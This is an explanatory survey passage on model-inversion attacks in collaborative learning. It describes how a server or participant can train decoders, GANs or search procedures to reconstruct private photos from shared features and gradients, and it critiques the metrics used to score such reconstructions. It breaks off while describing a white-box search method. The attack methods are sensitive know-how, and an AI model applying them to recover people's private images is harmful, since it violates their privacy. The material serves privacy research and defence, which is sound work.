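# Reconstructing private inputs from shared features and gradients with generators and discriminators

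## What collaborating parties share and why it can be inverted

In collaborative learning, several parties train or run a neural network together without sharing their raw data. For example, a phone might check its owner's face for a bank by taking a photo, running the first few layers of a neural network on it and sending the resulting numbers, called features, to a server. The server runs the remaining layers and decides whether the face is the owner's. It never receives the photo, but the features must differ from face to face for it to tell the owner from a stranger, so whoever runs the server can try to reconstruct the photo from them. Since 2017, researchers have trained neural networks to attempt such reconstructions, both from features and from the gradients and model updates that parties exchange during training.

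Encrypting the connection does not stop this, because the server has to decrypt the features to compute with them, and in most of the attacks the server is the attacker. *Tiny, On-Device Decision Makers with the MiniConv Library* (2025), a paper on vision models split between a small device and a server, recommends standard transport encryption against third parties who intercept the features.

The client network $f$ (the layers on the client) maps the private input $x$ to the features $z = f(x)$. The split point is the last of these layers. Papers also call features intermediate representations, activations, embeddings or "smashed data".

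### What crosses the wire

In federated learning nobody cuts the network. Each client trains a copy of the whole model on its own data and sends back only the change. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, proposed this with phones in mind, whose photos and typed messages are useful for training and also private. In each round the server picks a random fraction of the clients and sends them the current weights $w_t$. Client $k$ computes the gradient $g_k$ of the loss on its own data, which is one number per weight, describing how the loss changes when that weight changes. The server averages the gradients and takes a step:

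$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

where $n_k$ is the number of examples client $k$ holds, $n$ is the total and $\eta$ is the step size. In the variant called federated averaging, each client takes several such steps alone, and the server averages the resulting weights instead.

McMahan and colleagues argued that an update can never contain more information than the raw data, by the data processing inequality (no computation on data can add information about it), and that it will generally contain much less. The first claim is a theorem, but it gives only an upper bound. Their own footnote describes a case where the update reveals a great deal. If the model's input is a list of which words occur in a text, the non-zero entries of the gradient show exactly which words the user typed. They thought the sum of many gradients from a dense network would be harder to attack, though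 attacks were still possible.

Split learning divides one network between the client and the server instead of giving each a copy. In *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018), the client runs its layers $f$ on a batch and sends the resulting features to the server with the labels. The server runs the remaining layers, computes the loss, backpropagates through its layers and updates them. It then sends the client the gradient of the loss with respect to the features, which the client backpropagates through $f$ to update it. By the chain rule, the result is the same as if one machine had trained the whole network.

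With several clients, the clients take turns, and each picks up the client-side weights where the last one left them. Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020), in *Unleashing the Tiger*, point out what this does to the distribution of knowledge. In federated learning every party knows the architecture and all the weights. In split learning the server knows neither for $f$, while the clients pass $f$ around among themselves. (A hybrid, split federated learning, lets the clients work in parallel and then averages their copies of $f$. It needs a separate server for the averaging, because a single server would otherwise hold both halves of the network.)

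The main attraction of split learning is that it requires little computation from the client. In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues (2018) reported 0.15 teraflops per client, against 29.4 for federated learning, when 100 clients trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photos. The saving in bandwidth is less clear. In their other comparison, split learning transferred more data than federated learning with 100 clients (6 GB against 3) but less with 500 (1.2 GB against 2.4).

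Sending labels can also expose private information, since in a hospital the label may be the diagnosis. Both papers therefore describe a U-shaped form, in which the client keeps the last layers as well as the first. The client sends features to the server, which runs the middle layers and returns their output. The client then finishes the computation and calculates the loss against labels it never shares. Gradients travel the same route in reverse. This hides the labels but doesn't protect the inputs, because the server still receives the features at the first cut.

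In split inference, which takes place after training, the client sends $z$ and the server returns a prediction. They exchange no labels or gradients. He, Zhang and Lee (2019) note in *Model Inversion Attacks Against Collaborative Inference* that this looks safer than training because the model's weights do not depend on the new input and so hold no trace of it. The attacker can learn about that input only from the single message $z$.

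| | Client holds | Client sends | Client gets back | Server knows the client's weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | whole model | gradients or updated weights | new shared model | yes |
| Split learning | first layers | features and labels | gradients at the cut | no |
| U-shaped split learning | first and last layers | features; gradients at the second cut | output of the middle layers; gradients at the first cut | no |
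| Split inference | first layers | features | prediction | depends on the deployment |

That one message can be large. *Towards Large Model Feature Coding* (Pang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in today's large models, the client may transmit a transformer's hidden states along with its key and value caches (stored intermediate results that a language model reuses as it generates text). This data can be larger than the raw input. For one image, a single split point in the vision model DINOv3 yields an array of 1,029 by 4,096, or about 4.2 million numbers. Pang and colleagues are mostly concerned with bandwidth, but they also say the traffic increases the attack surface for privacy attacks.

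### Encoders, decoders and adversarial training

An encoder is a network that turns an input into another representation, often a shorter one, and a decoder is a network that turns the representation back. *Split Computing and Early Exiting for Deep Learning Applications* (Matsubara, Levorato and Restuccia, 2021) writes the pair used in compression as $z = F(x)$ and $\hat{x} = G(z)$, and judges it by the distance between $x$ and $\hat{x}$. In compression, the sender and receiver both want the reconstruction to succeed. In split inference, the client network is an encoder for which no one intended a decoder, and the attacker builds one.

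The direct way to do so is ordinary supervised learning. The attacker gathers inputs $x_i$ of the right kind, obtains the features $z_i$ for each, and adjusts the decoder's weights $\phi$ to minimise the squared error

$$\min_\phi \sum_i \left\| f^{-1}_\phi(z_i) - x_i \right\|^2 .$$

Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Model Inversion Attacks*, give this as the basic loss of what they call training-based attacks. The attacker trains the decoder first, and each new reconstruction then takes one pass through it. The notation $f^{-1}$ is customary, although $f$ may have no inverse.

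Many attacks add a second ingredient, the generative adversarial network or GAN, which Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced as a way to produce realistic samples. It consists of two networks. The generator $G$ turns a random vector $u$, the latent code, into a sample such as an image. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that the image is real and did not come from $G$. The two train against each other on

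$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\log D(x)\right] + \mathbb{E}_{u}\left[\log\left(1 - D(G(u))\right)\right].$$

The left-hand term is high when $D$ gives real images scores near 1, and the right-hand term is high when $D$ gives generated images scores near 0. $D$ is trained to raise the whole expression. $G$ appears only in the right-hand term and is trained to lower it by generating images that $D$ scores near 1. Goodfellow and colleagues compare $G$ to counterfeiters and $D$ to police. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017), a later introduction to GANs, describes this version as a zero-sum game, in which any gain for one network is an equal loss for the other.

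In each round of training, the generator turns a batch of sampled latent codes into images. The discriminator is shown these alongside a batch of real images, and its weights are adjusted slightly to make its verdicts more accurate. The discriminator is then frozen, and the generator produces a fresh batch. Backpropagation computes how each pixel would have to change to move the discriminator's score towards "real", then carries that signal back into the generator, whose weights are adjusted slightly in response. Early in training, the generated images are so poor that $D$ rejects them all with near certainty. The term $\log(1 - D(G(u)))$ is then almost flat and gives the generator little to learn from, so Goodfellow and colleagues train $G$ to maximise $\log D(G(u))$ instead, which gives a much stronger gradient at that stage.

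In theory, adversarial training converges when generated and real images follow the same distribution, and the best discriminator then outputs ½ for every image. The proof assumes that training can adjust the generator and discriminator functions freely, but *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* notes that the result does not carry over to real training, which adjusts the weights of two particular networks. In practice, the generator can also collapse, mapping many latent codes to the same image.

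This loss rewards $G$ for producing images that could pass for members of the real collection, even if they match no particular image in it. The discriminator can also compare any two sets of numbers, such as features from a client's network and features from the attacker's imitation of it. Training can then use the discriminator's output to make the two sets indistinguishable.

### What an attacker may know and do

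The attacker may be the server or another participant, and what each can see differs. In split learning, the server sees every client's features but not $f$, while a client receives $f$ on its turn but does not see the other clients' features. In federated learning, every participant sees the shared model as it changes from round to round. The server may also see each client's update, unless the clients combine their updates cryptographically before it can read them.

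A passive attacker, called honest-but-curious or semi-honest in the security literature, follows the protocol and only analyses the data it receives, whereas an active attacker departs from the protocol. Active attacks are a serious threat in split learning because the gradient the server sends back trains the client's layers, so a server can send a false gradient to train them towards a different objective. The server in split inference cannot influence the client's layers this way. Active attacks leave traces in the traffic that a client could look for, which is one reason researchers continue to study passive attacks.

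He et al. sort attackers by their access to the client network. A white-box attacker knows the weights of $f$, which is realistic when the phone runs a published model that anyone can download. A black-box attacker doesn't know the weights but can feed inputs to the client's part and see the features, and so can collect one training pair for a decoder from each query the system answers. A query-free attacker can do neither, and so must build an imitation of the client network, called a shadow model, and attack that instead. Attackers with less access tend to need more data to compensate. In the settings He et al. list, an attacker who can send queries may know nothing about the training data, whereas every query-free attacker knows at least its distribution.

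The server in split learning starts out query-free, and its task is harder because $f$ changes at every training step. Zhu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Passive Inference Attacks on Split Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, give such a server a public dataset that shares no examples with the private one but has a similar distribution. They defend this assumption by arguing that the parties must agree on the task and the kind of data before they can choose a network. That seems fair for "faces" or "chest X-rays", but it leaves open how similar the two distributions are. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey and benchmark of reconstruction attacks, distinguish an attacker who can draw from the same distribution as the private data, such as pictures of one specific person, from one who knows only that the data contain human faces. An attack that works for the first may not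 work for the second, and many papers test something close to the first by dividing one dataset into private and public parts.

Gupta and Raskar granted that the server could build a decoder to invert the features if the client revealed its weights, but argued that the server could not discover those weights. A fully connected layer with $N$ outputs has at least $N!$ equivalent orderings of its neurons, so with 4,096 neurons and one guess per second, the search would take longer than the age of the universe. The arithmetic is right, but it only bounds a search for the exact weights, which an attacker does not need. A decoder has to undo the mapping from inputs to features, and an attacker can train one using a shadow model that produces similar features, whatever its weights are. Pasquini and colleagues call the protection "security through obscurity".

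### Why the features may not settle the input

Suppose a picture has two pixels and is either (0,1) or (1,0), with equal chance. The client sends only the sum of the pixels, which is 1 in both cases. An attacker who receives the 1 knows that one pixel is bright but cannot tell which. Even white-box access, which would reveal that $f$ is addition, does not help, because the message does not contain that information.

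The attacker in this example already knows, independently of the message, that each pixel is 0 or 1. Without that knowledge, infinitely many pairs would fit just as well, including (0.3, 0.7) and (5, −4). The attacker can use it to narrow the candidates to two, but can't choose between them because they are equally likely. If the bright pixel were on the right in nine pictures out of ten, the attacker could always answer (0,1) and be right 90% of the time. That guess would be based on what pictures are generally like, and the client would still have revealed only the sum for this picture.

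Real features pose the same problem at a larger scale. Mathematicians call such problems ill-posed, and the usual remedy, which Zhou and colleagues give in general form, is to search for an input that balances two demands:

$$\hat{x}^* = \arg\min_{\hat{x}} \; \mathcal{L}\left(f(\hat{x}), z\right) + \lambda\, \mathcal{R}(\hat{x}).$$

The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the candidate's features are from the ones received. The prior $\mathcal{R}$ penalises implausible inputs, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. A simple choice for $\mathcal{R}$ is total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and so discourages speckle. It gives (0,1) and (1,0) the same penalty, so it cannot distinguish them. A generator trained on faces is a much richer prior, because it restricts the search to images that look like faces. A trained decoder also has a prior, which it learns from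 the auxiliary data rather than from a separate term. In each case the prior fills in whatever the features leave open, and the details it adds come from other people's pictures.

How much the features reveal about the input depends partly on where the network is split. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output, so by the data processing inequality a later layer can hold no more information about the input than an earlier one, and may well hold less. A pooling layer might keep only the largest of four neighbouring values, and ReLU, a common activation function, replaces every negative number with zero. Training for classification also doesn't reward keeping details that don't help identify the class, though it doesn't particularly penalize keeping them either. He and colleagues conclude that when the client holds many layers, the attacker has to increase $\lambda$ to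 rely more on the prior, because the features provide less evidence.

The width of the shared layer has a similar effect. The sum of two pixels is a layer one number wide. If the client also sent their difference, the attacker could solve for both pixels exactly. Matsubara and colleagues describe split networks with a deliberate bottleneck, a layer with few nodes or coarsely rounded outputs. They say only that its features "may lack information needed to fully reconstruct the original input data". In most applications they looked at, the features become smaller than the input only in the later layers, and putting those on a phone defeats much of the purpose of splitting the network. An early cut often sends more numbers than the photo contained. This does not prove that the photo is recoverable, but the features have ample capacity to hold the information needed to reconstruct it. Zhou and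 colleagues conclude that depth alone does not reliably prevent reconstruction.

### One particular input or a typical one

The phrase "model inversion" covers several aims, which the literature does not always distinguish. The attack that popularised the name, by Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, uses a trained model and its outputs, not messages from a victim's phone. For a face recogniser, the attacker picks one of the names the model can output and adjusts an image step by step until the model is highly confident that it shows that person. The model strongly associates the resulting image with the class, but *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (2022) states that this does not reconstruct any specific training example.

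Researchers call such an image a class representative. How much it reveals depends on the class. If all the training images under one label show the same person, the representative resembles that person and breaches their privacy. If the label is "car", the representative shows a car, perhaps one that nobody ever photographed. *Exploiting Unintended Feature Leakage in Collaborative Learning* (2018) states that representatives, including those made with GANs, look like the training data only when all members of the class look alike, as they do in face recognition and in MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. *Deep Models Under the GAN* (2017), in which the attacker is a participant who uses a GAN, concedes that older inversion methods may return prototypes with little resemblance to the data, so that an attacker "might think he has recovered sensitive information" and be wrong. But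 it holds that GAN samples reveal more because they closely resemble the training data. Both papers can be right about faces, but for varied classes the 2018 paper has the better argument, since a sample can resemble the training data in general without resembling any one person's contribution to it.

An attacker who inverts features instead wants to recover the particular photo that produced the received $z$, so there is one right answer, and anyone who holds the original can check the attempt against it. Gradients fall between a finished model and a single feature vector. They come from a known client at a known step, but they mix the examples of a whole batch, or of many batches if the client trained for a while before reporting. Wen and colleagues similarly distinguish attacks on the entire training set of a fixed model from attacks on only the data behind a particular change in the model.

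However, an attacker who has the features shared from a person's photo may not be able to recover what that person looks like. If the features carry little information and a generator supplies the rest, the result can be a sharp, convincing picture of a generic person.

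## How reconstructions are scored

To test an attack that reconstructs photos from their features, researchers run it on photos they already have. They compare each reconstruction with the original, which a real attacker would not have, and report an average score over the test set. Different scores measure quite different things, so the same attack can rank best on one and worst on another.

### Comparing pixels

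The simplest score is the mean squared error. For an original $x$ and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$ with $n$ pixel values each,

$$\text{MSE} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(x_i - \hat{x}_i\right)^2 .$$

The peak signal-to-noise ratio puts the same quantity on a logarithmic scale, in decibels:

$$\text{PSNR} = 10\log_{10}\frac{R^2}{\text{MSE}},$$

where $R$ is the range of the pixel values (1 if they run from 0 to 1). A better reconstruction has a lower MSE and a higher PSNR, and halving the MSE adds about 3 dB.

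Suppose a reconstruction has an MSE of 0.0212 on pixels scaled to [0,1]. Then $1/0.0212 \approx 47.2$, whose base-10 logarithm is about 1.674. The PSNR is ten times that, or about 16.7 dB. The square root of 0.0212 is about 0.15, so a typical pixel is off by about 15% of the distance from black to white.

Many networks take pixels scaled to [−1,1] instead. On that scale every difference doubles, so the MSE of the same reconstruction is four times larger, 0.0848. The PSNR stays at 16.7 dB if the researcher sets $R$ to 2, but drops to 10.7 dB if $R$ stays at 1. This makes MSEs from different papers hard to compare. For example, *GAN You See Me?* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists an MSE of 0.042 beside a PSNR of 21.20 dB, which would correspond to an MSE of about 0.0076 on the [0,1] scale. Another MSE in the same table is 1.048, which is impossible if every pixel lies between 0 and 1.

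A smaller problem is that the average PSNR can differ from the PSNR of the average MSE. Two reconstructions with MSEs of 0.001 and 0.1 have PSNRs of 30 and 10 dB, which average 20 dB, but their mean MSE of 0.0505 corresponds to a PSNR of 13 dB.

MSE and PSNR are pixel metrics. The remaining scores are perceptual metrics, meant to follow human judgement of similarity or realism. The oldest in common use, the structural similarity index (SSIM), compares small windows of the two images by their mean brightness $\mu$, their variance $\sigma^2$ and the covariance $\sigma_{x\hat{x}}$ between them:

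$$\text{SSIM} = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_{\hat{x}} + c_1)(2\sigma_{x\hat{x}} + c_2)}{(\mu_x^2 + \mu_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_1)(\sigma_x^2 + \sigma_{\hat{x}}^2 + c_2)} .$$

The small constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ keep the fraction stable where a window is nearly flat or dark. The final score is the average over all windows. It is 1 for identical images, near 0 when the patterns of light and dark are unrelated, and negative when one pattern reverses the other. SSIM weights every window equally, regardless of content. The survey *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* (2026) warns that a high SSIM may largely reflect the background, and that an imperfectly reconstructed face may still be identifiable.

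### Comparing images inside a trained network

LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images into a network already trained to classify photos and compares the activations at several layers. At layer $l$ and position $(h,w)$, let $a$ and $\hat{a}$ be the activations for the two images, each scaled to unit length. Then

$$\text{LPIPS} = \sum_l \frac{1}{H_l W_l}\sum_{h,w}\left\| w_l \odot \left(a^l_{hw} - \hat{a}^l_{hw}\right)\right\|^2 ,$$

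where $H_l$ and $W_l$ are the layer's height and width. The weights $w_l$ say how much each channel counts, and the metric's designers fitted them to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looked closer to an original. Lower is better. A slight shift of an edge changes many pixels but few of these activations, so LPIPS forgives it more readily than MSE does.

DISTS (deep image structure and texture similarity) also compares activations, but in much the same way that SSIM compares pixels. For each channel, it takes the mean over the whole image, which captures texture, and the covariance between the two images, which captures structure. Two photos of a lawn can therefore score as similar even if the blades of grass are in different places. Again, a lower score is better.

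Two different images can have a distance of zero when the metric compares their activations inside a network. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, point out that the first few layers often map different inputs to the same activations because of ReLU and pooling. The metric then can't detect differences that are also lost in the features an attacker tries to invert.

The Fréchet inception distance, FID, compares two whole sets of images. It runs each set through a standard classifier, Inception v3, and summarises the resulting activations by a mean $\nu$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. Wen and colleagues give the distance between the originals and the reconstructions as

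$$\text{FID} = \left\|\nu_{\text{tar}} - \nu_{\text{rec}}\right\|^2 + \operatorname{tr}\!\left(\Sigma_{\text{tar}} + \Sigma_{\text{rec}} - 2\left(\Sigma_{\text{tar}}^{1/2}\,\Sigma_{\text{rec}}\,\Sigma_{\text{tar}}^{1/2}\right)^{1/2}\right).$$

This formula does not compare each reconstruction with its original, so an attack would get the same FID if it returned every victim's face under somebody else's name. FID can also mislead as a measure of realism. On the celebrity photos of the CelebA dataset, Wen and colleagues found that one attack produced images that were clearly faces, while another produced some that were hardly recognisable as anything. The second attack had the better FID (235 against 358, where lower is better), but the first scored better on MSE, PSNR and SSIM.

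No-reference scores rate each image without comparing it to the original, so a flawless photo of the wrong person can score well. NIQE, the natural image quality evaluator, measures how far the local statistics of an image's pixels lie from those of natural photographs, and lower scores are better. MUSIQ is a transformer trained on human ratings of picture quality, and higher scores are better.

NIQE can also misjudge image quality. When Li and colleagues tested attacks on 64-by-64-pixel faces with a deep split point, the best NIQE went to an older attack, a baseline for their own generator-based search, whose reconstructions were almost pure noise. They attributed this to NIQE being unstable on small images and left it out of their tests of defences. Image size may not be the whole explanation, because *What Your Features Reveal* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar result on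 photos from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday images. On features from the network AlexNet, the attack with the best NIQE had the lowest PSNR of the six methods, 11.07 dB, and a classifier recognised the right object in only 1.2% of its reconstructions.

### Why squared error blurs

Return to the two-pixel picture, which is (0,1) or (1,0) with equal chance, while the server receives only the sum. Suppose the attacker answers $(a, 1-a)$. If the picture was (0,1), both pixels are off by $a$ and the MSE is $a^2$. If it was (1,0), the MSE is $(1-a)^2$. The expected error,

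$$\tfrac{1}{2}a^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2,$$

is smallest at $a = 0.5$, where it equals 0.25. The best answer under squared error is therefore (0.5, 0.5), two grey pixels, which is a picture that never occurs.

An attacker who instead picks one of the two real candidates at random is exactly right half the time, with an MSE of 0, and wrong on both pixels the other half, with an MSE of 1. The expected MSE is 0.5, twice that of the grey answer and so about 3 dB worse. Yet this answer always looks real. (SSIM hardly separates the two strategies. With its usual constants and the two pixels as one window, the grey answer scores 0.004 and the random pick averages 0.002.)

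*Conditioning Source and Velocity* (Perera, Merlos and colleagues, 2026) describes the output of a decoder trained on squared error as approximately the mean of all the images that share the received features. This mean is sharp where those images agree and blurry where they differ, perhaps in the strands of someone's hair.

A discriminator corrects this. After seeing a few real pictures it would reject grey pixels every time, so an attacker can add its verdict to the decoder's loss:

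$$\ell = \ell_{\text{distortion}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{adv}} .$$

With a large enough $\lambda$, the decoder's output moves to (0,1) or (1,0). The discriminator scores both as equally realistic, so it doesn't help the decoder choose the true one, and half the outputs are wrong. These wrong outputs look just like correct ones, whereas the grey output showed which pixels the attacker did not know.

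### The price of realism

Blau and Michaeli proved that this conflict is general. They study image restoration, in which an algorithm estimates an image $X$ from a degraded version $Y$, such as a noisy or shrunken copy. Feature inversion fits the same description if $Y$ is the features. They define distortion as the expected distance between the original and the estimate $\hat{X}$. Perceptual quality, in their sense, has nothing to do with the original. It is the distance $d$ between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs, and it determines how often the best possible judge could tell the two apart. The perception-distortion function is the best realism an algorithm can reach at a given distortion $D$:

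$$P(D) = \min_{p_{\hat{X}|Y}} d\left(p_X, p_{\hat{X}}\right) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[\Delta(X,\hat{X})\right] \le D .$$

A lower $P$ means more realistic images. By the theorem, $P(D)$ never rises as $D$ grows, and it is convex for the usual choices of $d$. An algorithm on this curve can reduce its error only by making its images less realistic. Convexity makes this tradeoff steepest at the ends, so an attack that already has nearly the lowest possible error can gain a lot of realism for a small loss of accuracy. The result holds for any distortion measure $\Delta$, including SSIM and distances between deep features, although the tradeoff tended to be milder for measures that capture what an image shows.

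The theorem does not prevent a poor attack from improving on both measures. It also assumes that the features $Y$ do not determine the photo $X$. If they do, an attacker can return the exact photo without sacrificing either measure.

Blau and Michaeli also showed that, for squared error, requiring perfect realism at most doubles the smallest achievable MSE, a loss of 3 dB. In the two-pixel picture, it exactly doubles the MSE. The attacker reaches this bound by drawing one image at random from those that fit the features, according to their probabilities given the features, instead of averaging them. The original and the draw are then independent samples from the same distribution. Each lies at an expected squared distance $D_{\min}$ from the average, so the expected squared distance between them is $2D_{\min}$.

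There is a continuous range between the two extremes. In *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021) derived the exact tradeoff curve between squared error and realism, measuring realism by the Wasserstein-2 distance (how far one distribution has to move to become the other). They also showed how to build the best estimators along the curve from the two at its ends.

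Perfect realism here is a property of the whole set of outputs. In the skewed version of the example, where the bright pixel is on the right nine times out of ten, always answering (0,1) produces outputs that each look real, but (1,0) never appears. The expected MSE is 0.1. Drawing the two answers in the right proportions raises it to 0.18, twice the 0.09 of the best squared-error answer, (0.1, 0.9). Blau and Michaeli saw the same effect when they denoised a set of handwritten digits that included some blank squares. Always choosing the most probable image returned more and more blanks as the noise increased.

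The 3 dB bound is relative to the smallest possible error, which may itself be large, so meeting the bound does not guarantee an accurate reconstruction. If the features contained nothing about the face, an attacker could return random photos of strangers, which would be perfectly realistic and still within 3 dB of the smallest possible error.

Results on feature inversion show the conflict in practice. Perera and colleagues compared several attacks, including their own flow-matching decoder, on features from five vision networks. FeatInv had the best MUSIQ score on every network, but its LPIPS and DISTS distances from the originals were roughly double the decoder's. On the ConvNeXt network, its PSNR was also 5.6 dB lower. Blau and Michaeli recommend always reporting one score that uses the original together with one that does not. If only MUSIQ had been reported here, FeatInv would wrongly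 have ranked first.

### Whether the scores agree with people

None of this establishes that a better score means a worse breach of privacy. Sun, Gazagnadou and colleagues (2023) tested that directly with human annotators in *Privacy Assessment on Reconstructed Images*. They trained 14 classifiers on each of five datasets and reconstructed images from the classifiers' gradients. Five people judged each reconstruction, and the majority judgment was used. For everyday objects, annotators chose a label from a list of up to 20 candidates, or "none", and the image counted as leaked if the label matched the one given to the original. For faces and dog breeds, where naming the class is too hard, annotators saw the original beside a reconstruction and said whether both showed the same person or breed. Some pairs were deliberately mismatched to limit bias.

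Sun and colleagues then ranked the 14 classifiers by how often people recognised the reconstructions, and again by each metric. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's τ, which takes the number of classifier pairs that both rankings put in the same order, subtracts the number they put in opposite orders, and divides the result by the total number of pairs. A τ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation. In the table, signs are flipped where needed so that a positive number always means agreement.

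| Dataset | PSNR | SSIM | LPIPS | FID | SemSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (small photos) | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.71 |
| Caltech-101 (objects) | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 0.69 |
| Imagenette (objects) | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| Stanford Dogs (breeds) | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.59 |

Fourteen classifiers make 91 pairs. On faces, PSNR agreed with people on the order of 71 pairs (τ = 0.56), while FID agreed on 50, barely more than chance. LPIPS, which its designers had fitted to human judgements of similarity, did worse than PSNR on three of the five datasets. A reconstruction can resemble the original in texture and colour without revealing what the original showed.

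The last column is Sun and colleagues' own proposal, SemSim, for semantic similarity. They trained a network $g$ on triplets consisting of an original $x$, a reconstruction $x^+$ that people recognised and another, $x^-$, that they did not. The loss is

$$\max\left\{\,d(x, x^+) - d(x, x^-) + \alpha,\; 0\,\right\},$$

where $d$ is the distance between the outputs of $g$. It falls to zero once the recognisable reconstruction lies closer to the original than the unrecognisable one by at least the margin $\alpha$. The SemSim score of a new reconstruction is its distance from the original, so a low score means a serious leak. Each figure in the table comes from a version trained on the other four datasets, which makes the improvement fairly convincing. It also held up on three attacks absent from its training data.

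Still, all of these attacks inverted gradients, and the study ranked classifiers by averages, so a τ of 0.7 is little help in judging how far to trust the score of a single picture. Sun and colleagues also warn that SemSim may do worse on very different kinds of images. *Enabling Privacy-Aware AI-Based Ergonomic Analysis* (2025) nevertheless uses it as the main privacy score for deliberately obscured video of factory workers.

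### Measuring what the picture gives away

A more direct approach is to try to use the reconstruction. For faces, the natural test is re-identification, which uses a face recogniser to find the closest match in a gallery of real photos and checks whether it is the victim. For other private facts, such as age or a diagnosis, a classifier can try to predict them from the reconstruction. *Privacy Attacks on Machine Learning via Explainable AI* recommends reporting such a test alongside a similarity score, and giving results as an improvement over what the attacker could have guessed anyway. In the skewed two-pixel example, that guess is already right 90% of the time.

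Pixel error can change only modestly when the recognizable content of a reconstruction changes a lot. *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026) reconstructed handwritten digits while varying how many bits of information leaked. At 8 bits, the average reconstruction error was 0.85 on the paper's own scale, and most of six example digits came out as the wrong digit. At 30 bits, the error was still 0.65, but all six were right. The attack could only output weighted mixes of other people's digits, so its pixel error stayed high even when the digit was readable.

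Classifier agreement is the easiest test of content to run. A classifier labels the reconstruction, and the attack succeeds if the label matches the original's class. The test's value depends on the classifier. Sun and colleagues used classifiers as judges on CIFAR-100. One with 82% accuracy on ordinary test images agreed with people at a τ of 0.70, about as well as SemSim, but one with 65% accuracy reached only 0.50. Classifiers also accept images that no person would. Wen and colleagues show examples that look like random noise but that a classifier assigned to the intended class with more than 90% confidence.

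Ho, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Model Inversion Evaluation*, found this problem on a large scale in attacks that reconstruct a person's face from a trained face recogniser. Researchers in that field usually train a second recogniser on the same private photos and count a reconstruction as a success if the second recogniser identifies it as the target. Ho and colleagues instead showed each reconstruction to a vision-language model, Gemini 2.0, beside four real photos of the target, and asked whether they all showed the same person. On real photos, the model accepted 94% of true matches and rejected 96% of false ones. They report that its judgments also align well with human ones.

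One well-known attack had a success rate of 91% when scored by the second recogniser and 28% when scored by Gemini. The recogniser had accepted 90% of the faces that Gemini rejected. It isn't lenient in general, because it accepted fewer than 1% when Ho and colleagues gave it photos of random strangers with random names. Their explanation is that the attack adjusts an image until the first recogniser is confident, which can produce patterns that trigger the recogniser without resembling the person. A second recogniser trained on the same people for the same task responds to the same patterns.

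The inflation is probably smaller for a decoder that maps features directly to images, because it does not optimise a picture in this way. But some feature-inversion attacks search for an image whose features match the received ones, and their scores can also be inflated if the judge resembles the client network. Ren and colleagues measured accuracy with a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and one of the networks they attacked was also a ResNet-50. At that network's deepest split point, an attack that searches for each image separately scored 27% accuracy with the ResNet-50 judge, but a vision-language model identified the right object in only 9% of the attack's reconstructions.

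That second figure is LVLM-C, one of two scores that Ren and colleagues introduced with their attack, FIA-Flow. A vision-language model (they used gpt-4o-mini) describes the original and the reconstruction separately, then judges whether the two descriptions have the same main object. LVLM-C, for consistency, is the percentage of pairs judged to match. LVLM-PL, for privacy leakage, is the BERTScore between the two descriptions, a similarity computed from a language model's representations of their words.

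The content scores can distinguish between attacks that have nearly the same PSNR. At the same deep split point, PSNR was 20.31 dB for FIA-Flow and 20.36 dB for a simpler version without its generative stage. The classifier recognised the object in 36.8% of FIA-Flow's images and 4.4% of the simpler version's, and their LVLM-C scores were 18.0% and 6.3%.

LVLM-PL is much harder to interpret. In the same experiment, FIA-Flow scored 0.902 and the simpler version 0.878. The classifier recognised none of the images reconstructed by an older attack, yet that attack still scored 0.860. The best result on any of the networks was 0.929. English descriptions of any two pictures are evidently quite similar, so a score of 0.86 may mean no leakage. Scoring descriptions of unrelated photos would show what score to expect when nothing leaks.

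Another check doesn't need the original, so an attacker could run it during a real attack. Perera and colleagues feed the reconstruction back through the client network and measure how far the resulting features are from the ones received. A large distance shows that the reconstruction is wrong, but a small one is weaker evidence that it is right, since (0,1), (1,0) and the grey answer all add up to 1 and would all have a distance of zero.

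## Decoders trained on matched inputs and features

An attacker can use the distance between a reconstruction's features and the received features to guide the search for an input, as well as to check the result. If the attacker knows the client network, they can start from a blank picture and keep adjusting it until its features match. The white-box attacker in He et al., the first systematic study of input recovery in split inference, uses this method. The study's black-box and query-free attackers don't know the weights, so they need other methods. All three attackers are passive.

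### Searching with a known client network

He and colleagues call the white-box method regularised maximum likelihood estimation, or rMLE. It minimises the squared distance between the features plus a total variation penalty:

$$\hat{x} = \arg\min_{x} \; \left\| f(x) - z \right\|^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{TV}(x),$$

$$\mathrm{TV}(x) = \sum_{p}\left( a_p^2 + b_p^2 \right)^{\beta/2}.$$

The sum runs over all pixels $p$, and $a_p$ and $b_p$ are the differences in value between $p$ and its neighbours below and to the right. With $\beta = 1$, the value they used, the penalty allows a sharp edge between two regions.

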